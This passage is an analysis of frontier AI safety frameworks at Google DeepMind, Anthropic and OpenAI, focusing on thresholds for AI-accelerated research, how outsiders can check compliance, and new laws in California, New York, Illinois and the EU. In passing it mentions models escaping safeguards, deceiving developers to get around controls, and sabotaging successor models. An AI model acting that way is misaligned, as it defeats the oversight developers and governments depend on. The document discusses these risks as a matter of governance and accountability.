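Under Google DeepMind's rules, the model has reached the acceleration level, for which the company recommends security level 3 (SL3). The company could not release the model or use it to automate more research without an approved safety case and adequate security. It could continue training the model if it judged SL2 adequate. If it did not, the rules only imply that it should stop training.

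Anthropic's rules would probably not require any delay, because its competitors are too close for it to be clearly ahead and it has no strong evidence that they are careful. It would have to continue its security projects, monitor its own development work and publish a report on the risks. Its Responsible Scaling Officer would still have to approve relevant decisions about development and deployment, but the policy sets no minimum security level for that approval. The security shortfall would be larger than under Google DeepMind's recommendation, since Anthropic recommends about SL4 at this point.

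If the competitors are instead two years behind, Anthropic would have to delay both training and deployment until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, which it could hardly do with SL2 security. Anthropic's policy is the strictest of the three for a company with a clear lead.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a doubling is well short of the fivefold speed-up, so the model would be at High unless OpenAI also judged it a superhuman researcher. OpenAI would need security that met its own High standard, which does not use RAND's scale, and could not release the model without sufficient safeguards. The rules do not require OpenAI to stop training if it lacks that security. They also require no separate approval for using the model in research, which makes them weaker than Google DeepMind's on internal use.

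| Activity with doubled pace and SL2 security | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Must wait | May continue if competitors are close; must wait if clearly ahead | Must wait |
| Automating more research | Must wait | Same as for release | Left open |
| Further training | May continue if it judges security adequate | Same as for release | Left open |

The outcome would have been different under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which required security against state attackers if AI research accelerated dramatically. With SL2 protection, the company would have had to pause training unless interim measures gave the same assurance or it invoked the exception for when competitors were careless. It would have needed evidence to invoke that exception, and it has none in this case.

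### If AI can do all of the research

Now suppose the company's AI can do everything its researchers do at the same cost, and the company has improved its security to SL3. Its competitors are still close.

Under Google DeepMind's rules, training could continue on the same terms as before. Because the model has reached the automation level, the recommended security would rise to SL4, but the same activities would need approval and the company could still judge SL3 adequate.

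Anthropic's rules place no new duty on a company that has already doubled its pace when it no longer needs its researchers, because full automation and a doubled pace are two ways to meet the same threshold. In its advice to the industry, Anthropic does recommend that developers treat safety evidence with great suspicion once AI systems produce much of it. It has suggested adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, but not a later one.

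Full automation of AI research would change OpenAI's rules the most. OpenAI defines Critical as full automation, so it would have to halt further development if it had not yet specified a standard for that level. It would then go from having no explicit rule against training to having the only unqualified one. If it had a standard ready, its leadership would instead have to decide whether SL3 was good enough to continue, and could accept the remaining risk.

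OpenAI does not specify whether its halt on "further development" covers only the model that reached Critical or all equally capable models. This gap matters most at this level because, on the narrow reading, the company could stop training the automated researcher and have it work on a successor, although the rule requiring safeguards during development would still apply. Anthropic's 2025 promise ruled this out by covering every model of comparable or greater ability. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has an equivalent rule.

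## Checking whether Google DeepMind keeps to the framework

Outsiders can check what Google DeepMind has published, when it published it, and whether its documents agree with each other, but very few of the judgements behind those documents. This is a bigger problem for AI research than for weapons or cyberattacks, because so much of the evidence comes from the company's own work.

| What outsiders can look for | What it shows about the AI research thresholds | What stays private |
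|---|---|---|
| The four versions of the framework | The wording in force on any date since May 2024 | Why the company removed things, and how staff interpret words such as "substantially" |
| Model cards and safety reports | The verdict on a model, some test scores and a short explanation | The exact alert threshold, records of research speed, and response plans |
| Outside evaluations | How well a released Gemini model does research tasks | Unreleased models, and how Google uses them |
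| Disclosures to governments | Almost nothing, because governments receive them in confidence | Whether Google has made any, and their content |
| Legal filings in California and the EU | That Google has a duty to report | Most of the content |

Google DeepMind keeps all four versions on its website, so anyone can compare them line by line and find changes that the company's own summaries leave out. Version 3.1 lists its main changes from version 3.0 but gives only dates and links for the earlier versions. According to the GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1 was also the only one published without a press release. The company instead added a few sentences to the September 2025 post by Flynn and colleagues, which now describes two versions, so a quotation from it may refer to either one.

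To interpret a safety report, readers need the version of the framework in force at the time. Google DeepMind found both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to be below the AI research thresholds, but it judged them by different definitions. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, a model reached the acceleration level only if it had already been used to accelerate AI research, so the finding for Gemini 3 Pro rules out less than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

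In version 3.1, Google DeepMind does not promise to publish these reports. The section on disclosures covers governments and, possibly, "other external organizations". Google DeepMind could stop publishing its verdicts on AI research without breaking the framework, although doing so would conflict with the laws described below.

### What was in place by early 2025

Google DeepMind launched the framework in May 2024 and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. In its February 2025 post announcing version 2.0, the company wrote that it had built the framework into its safety and governance processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. By then it had also settled two questions that version 1.0 had left open: which security level it recommended for each threshold, and how it would review the release of a model that had reached one.

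By its own account, the company met its target, but outsiders have little evidence to confirm this. The technical report with Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on AI research tasks, published in late June 2025, shows that the company was testing for these abilities by then, but not when staff first had a working response plan or who would have approved one.

For AI research, the company has so far needed only the early steps of the process. It has tested models and concluded that they were below the thresholds, so it has never had to review a safety case for a model at the acceleration level. Flynn and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the company conducts these reviews when a model reaches a relevant critical level, but the process has not yet been used for AI research and may fail the first time. Google DeepMind could test it by writing a practice safety case for a current research agent and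 asking outsiders to criticise it.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known complaint about the company's record is that it published a safety report late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune reports that Google published a simplified six-page card about three weeks later, and that one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". In May, Google said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version of the model. That report appeared in late June, three months after the public release.

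In an open letter published in August by the activist group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed the commitments had promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. The lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained that the model card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

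A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. The spokesperson added that the institute and other outside testers check the company's models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This answered the question about the institute, but in the statement Fortune quoted, the company did not explain why the report was late or describe what the institute had tested.

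Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview. If the duty to report starts when a company finishes a model and offers it for general use, the June report was roughly on time. If it starts when the public can use the model, Google was three weeks late with the short card and three months late with the full report. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt the second, stricter definition, which is better because a model can do as much harm during a preview as afterwards.

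The framework likewise did not require an approved safety case for a preview until version 3.0. That version appeared less than four weeks after Fortune's story, but no public evidence shows that the letter prompted the change. The lawmakers also wanted a fixed timetable for safety reports, and the name of every outside tester with the dates of their work. The company has not added either request to the framework.

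Google was not unusual in this. Fortune notes that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. Google's practice has since improved. It published a separate framework report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month it released the model.

For AI research, though, even a report published on the day of release can come late, because Google may already have used the model in its own research for months.

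### The move of the responsibility team

Some of the people who test Gemini for dangerous abilities no longer work in the same organisation as the people who build it. Google planned this move for early September 2026. DIGITIMES gave only an outline of it. The details come from Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who reviewed the internal email announcing the move. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarises her account in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

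According to that summary, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

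None of the team's reported duties concerns the AI research thresholds, so the move may not directly affect those thresholds. But the staff's worry about access would be even more serious for AI research. Someone testing a model's knowledge of pathogens mainly needs the model and a good set of questions, but someone judging whether AI has sped up Gemini's development needs to know what the Gemini teams are doing, how long it takes them, and how much of the work they have handed to agents.

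The move does not seem to break any commitment. The framework doesn't specify which team does the assessments, and the GovAI review points out that version 3.1 calls the company "Google", while earlier versions used "Google DeepMind". The wording therefore allows the work to be done by a team in global affairs or one in the laboratory.

Outsiders can look for effects in the next few safety reports. If Google starts running fewer tests, drops outside testers or gives shorter explanations, the staff's concerns will look justified. Reports as detailed as the one on Gemini 4 Argon would be mildly reassuring, but they would not show whether assessors had lost an argument about a verdict.

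### The promise to inform governments

Google DeepMind has promised to inform governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to the public. It may share the model's relevant characteristics, evaluation results, and plans for reducing the risk.

Google DeepMind judges whether the conditions of its promise to share information are met. It must conclude that the model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk that nothing has mitigated, and it must think that sharing the information would make frontier AI safer. Even then, it only aims to share, "where appropriate" and subject to confidentiality. The company doesn't say which authority it would tell or when.

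The promise to inform governments covers only "unmitigated" risks, which excludes most of the cases that matter for AI research. Suppose Google DeepMind finds that a Gemini model has doubled the pace of its research. Staff write a safety case, and the governance body approves it. The company then considers the risk mitigated, so it does not have to tell any government about the speedup. Governments would need this information even if every safeguard worked, because the structural risk is that they will not have time to react.

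The promise seems designed for an emergency, such as a model escaping its safeguards or having its weights stolen. It is useful for that, but it would be much more useful if the company firmly committed with the word "will" and set a deadline. For gradual acceleration, a better rule would require the company to notify governments whenever a model reached either AI research threshold, regardless of how much risk the company thought remained.

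Outsiders can't check whether Google DeepMind has kept the promise. If no government has announced a disclosure, there may have been no dangerous model, Google may have decided that the conditions were not met, or a government may have kept the information confidential.

### What California's law adds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned parts of the framework from a voluntary policy into a legal duty. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm summary, lists four main requirements, some of which apply only to large developers. A developer must publish a framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

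Google exceeds the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, and the announcement by the Governor of California (2025) describes it as one of the state's companies worth more than $3 trillion. But the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers often do not disclose how much computing power they used, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether the law covers a particular Gemini model.

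The report at release must include the results of risk assessments, third-party involvement, and the steps the developer took to comply with its framework, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). This largely settles the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro for future models. A public preview makes a model available to third parties, so Google could not launch a covered model that way today and wait three weeks to publish a card.

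For the AI research thresholds, the more important duty is to comply with the framework. METR quotes the law as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The GovAI review notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate framework to meet their legal obligations, and that Google DeepMind does not appear to have done so. If that is right, the law requires Google to follow the Frontier Safety Framework itself. Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to argue that the law does not bind them to their better-known safety policies.

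How much this helps depends on how firmly Google worded each commitment. If the company found that a model had reached the acceleration level and then let it automate Gemini research without approval, it would clearly violate its framework, which allows such deployments "only after" approval. If it measured a doubling of the pace and decided that this was not "substantial", a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation. Nobody could enforce the many statements about what the company "may" do.

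The law also covers risks from AI research less well than risks from weapons. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through routes such as help with weapons or a model evading its developer's control. A model that sabotaged its successor might well meet this definition, but faster AI progress is not one of the listed routes, so a laboratory that advanced too quickly for legislators to keep up would not.

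However, the law also covers a developer's internal use of its own models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous research agent before Google released anything based on it. An incident report could do the same. The law requires one if, for example, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't read the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules.

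Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is like a ten-cent fine for someone with $300,000. A public finding that Google had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

The protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fine. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and recover their legal fees if they win. Outsiders have no right to sue over the rest of the law. The evidence about AI research is inside the company, so a violation would most likely come to light through an employee who knew, for example, that a research agent had been running for two months without approval.

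California's legislature intended the law to do little more than this. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency" and said it was much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The state does not decide whether a model has reached a threshold or whether the safeguards are good enough.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

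Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Google's revenue is well above that amount. The shorter deadline would help mainly if something had already gone wrong, because reaching an AI research threshold is not an incident in the ordinary sense.

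Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this when the law passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Google should count as a large developer there too. An auditor with good access could see much of what is now private, such as the alert threshold for AI research, the date the Gemini teams began using a model, and who approved that use.

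The framework's vagueness would still limit an audit of compliance. Suppose the auditor finds a memo in which staff estimated that AI had raised the pace of research to 1.8 times its old rate and concluded that the increase was not substantial. The auditor could confirm that Google had made an assessment and followed its procedure, but would have no standard for calling the conclusion wrong. If Google had written down beforehand that it would treat anything over 1.5 times as substantial, the auditor could identify the error. The first audits are also more than a year away, and a model could reach the acceleration level before then.

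Google has signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For Google, the maximum fine would be billions of dollars, so the European rules give it a much stronger financial reason to comply than California's do.

The code also requires signatories, in the passage that METR quotes, to define "measurable" tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The acceleration level is hard to describe as measurable while the framework gives no numbers for "substantially" and "historical rates". If a Gemini model reached the automation level, Google would presumably need to define a higher tier, which the framework does not have.

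Google may use different or more precise tiers in the documents it gives the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models. The public sees little of that material. The "Loss of Control" heading in the Gemini 4 Argon report may reflect the code's influence, since loss of control is one of the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess.

### Rewriting the framework before a threshold applies

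A company can lawfully change its framework as a model approaches a threshold. California law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does not require the state's consent or forbid a developer from weakening a commitment.

Suppose Google DeepMind's staff notice in March that the pace of research has nearly doubled. In April, the company could redefine the acceleration level as a tripling, publish the new version of the framework, and explain that a doubling had turned out to be manageable. If the pace then reached double the old rate in June, the model would not have reached the level, and the company would not need a safety case for its research agents. This would probably be legal in California as long as the explanation was honest.

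Anthropic has done something similar. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, it replaced its promise to pause.

If Google DeepMind found that a model had reached the acceleration level and let it automate research without approval, changing the framework afterward would not undo the violation. The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they comply with their frameworks, so a company that hid a finding until it had changed the definition of that level would be taking a real legal risk.

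Version 3.1 was the company's first rewrite of the framework after SB 53 took effect. The company did not list one of the changes, the deletion of "for example" from the conditions for accepting risk. That deletion made the framework stricter, so nobody is likely to complain about it. An unlisted change that loosened the framework would be a better test of what the state considers material.

Google DeepMind promises to review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the framework or the company's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The review covers whether the framework is still suitable and whether the company has followed it. Governance bodies inside the company see the result, but Google DeepMind doesn't promise to publish it. The next review is due by April 2027. Outsiders would learn more about compliance from even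 a one-page summary of any departures from the framework than they have since 2024.

### How outsiders have rated the framework

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 had all nine, as did the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The framework therefore covers the expected subjects, but the comparison does not measure how strong the commitments are, since a firm promise and a loosely worded one count the same.

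The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts assessed seven companies on 33 indicators, using public information and a survey of the companies. Google DeepMind received a C−, behind Anthropic with a C+ and OpenAI with a C. No company scored above a D for its planning against existential risks. Google DeepMind told The Guardian that its approach to safety went well beyond what the assessment had captured.

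That reply is partly fair, because graders can't give credit for work they can't see. But it is also an admission that the public record is a poor guide to what the company does, and Google can change that by publishing more. The grade covers the company's whole approach to safety, including matters unrelated to AI research, and predates versions 3.0 and 3.1.

The GovAI researcher's review is the most detailed of the three on the current version. It gives no score and represents the researcher's view, not GovAI's. It calls version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement", mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security for misuse risks. Its main criticism is that Google DeepMind may involve outside experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when, what role they will have, or what information they will receive. The review suggests that the company publish reports on the overall risk from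 its models, as Anthropic does, with outside review under certain conditions.

For AI research, that suggestion would help more than another set of grades. METR was able to check Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration because it had the private version of such a report. Nobody outside Google has published a comparable check of the finding that Gemini 4 Argon caused no significant acceleration.
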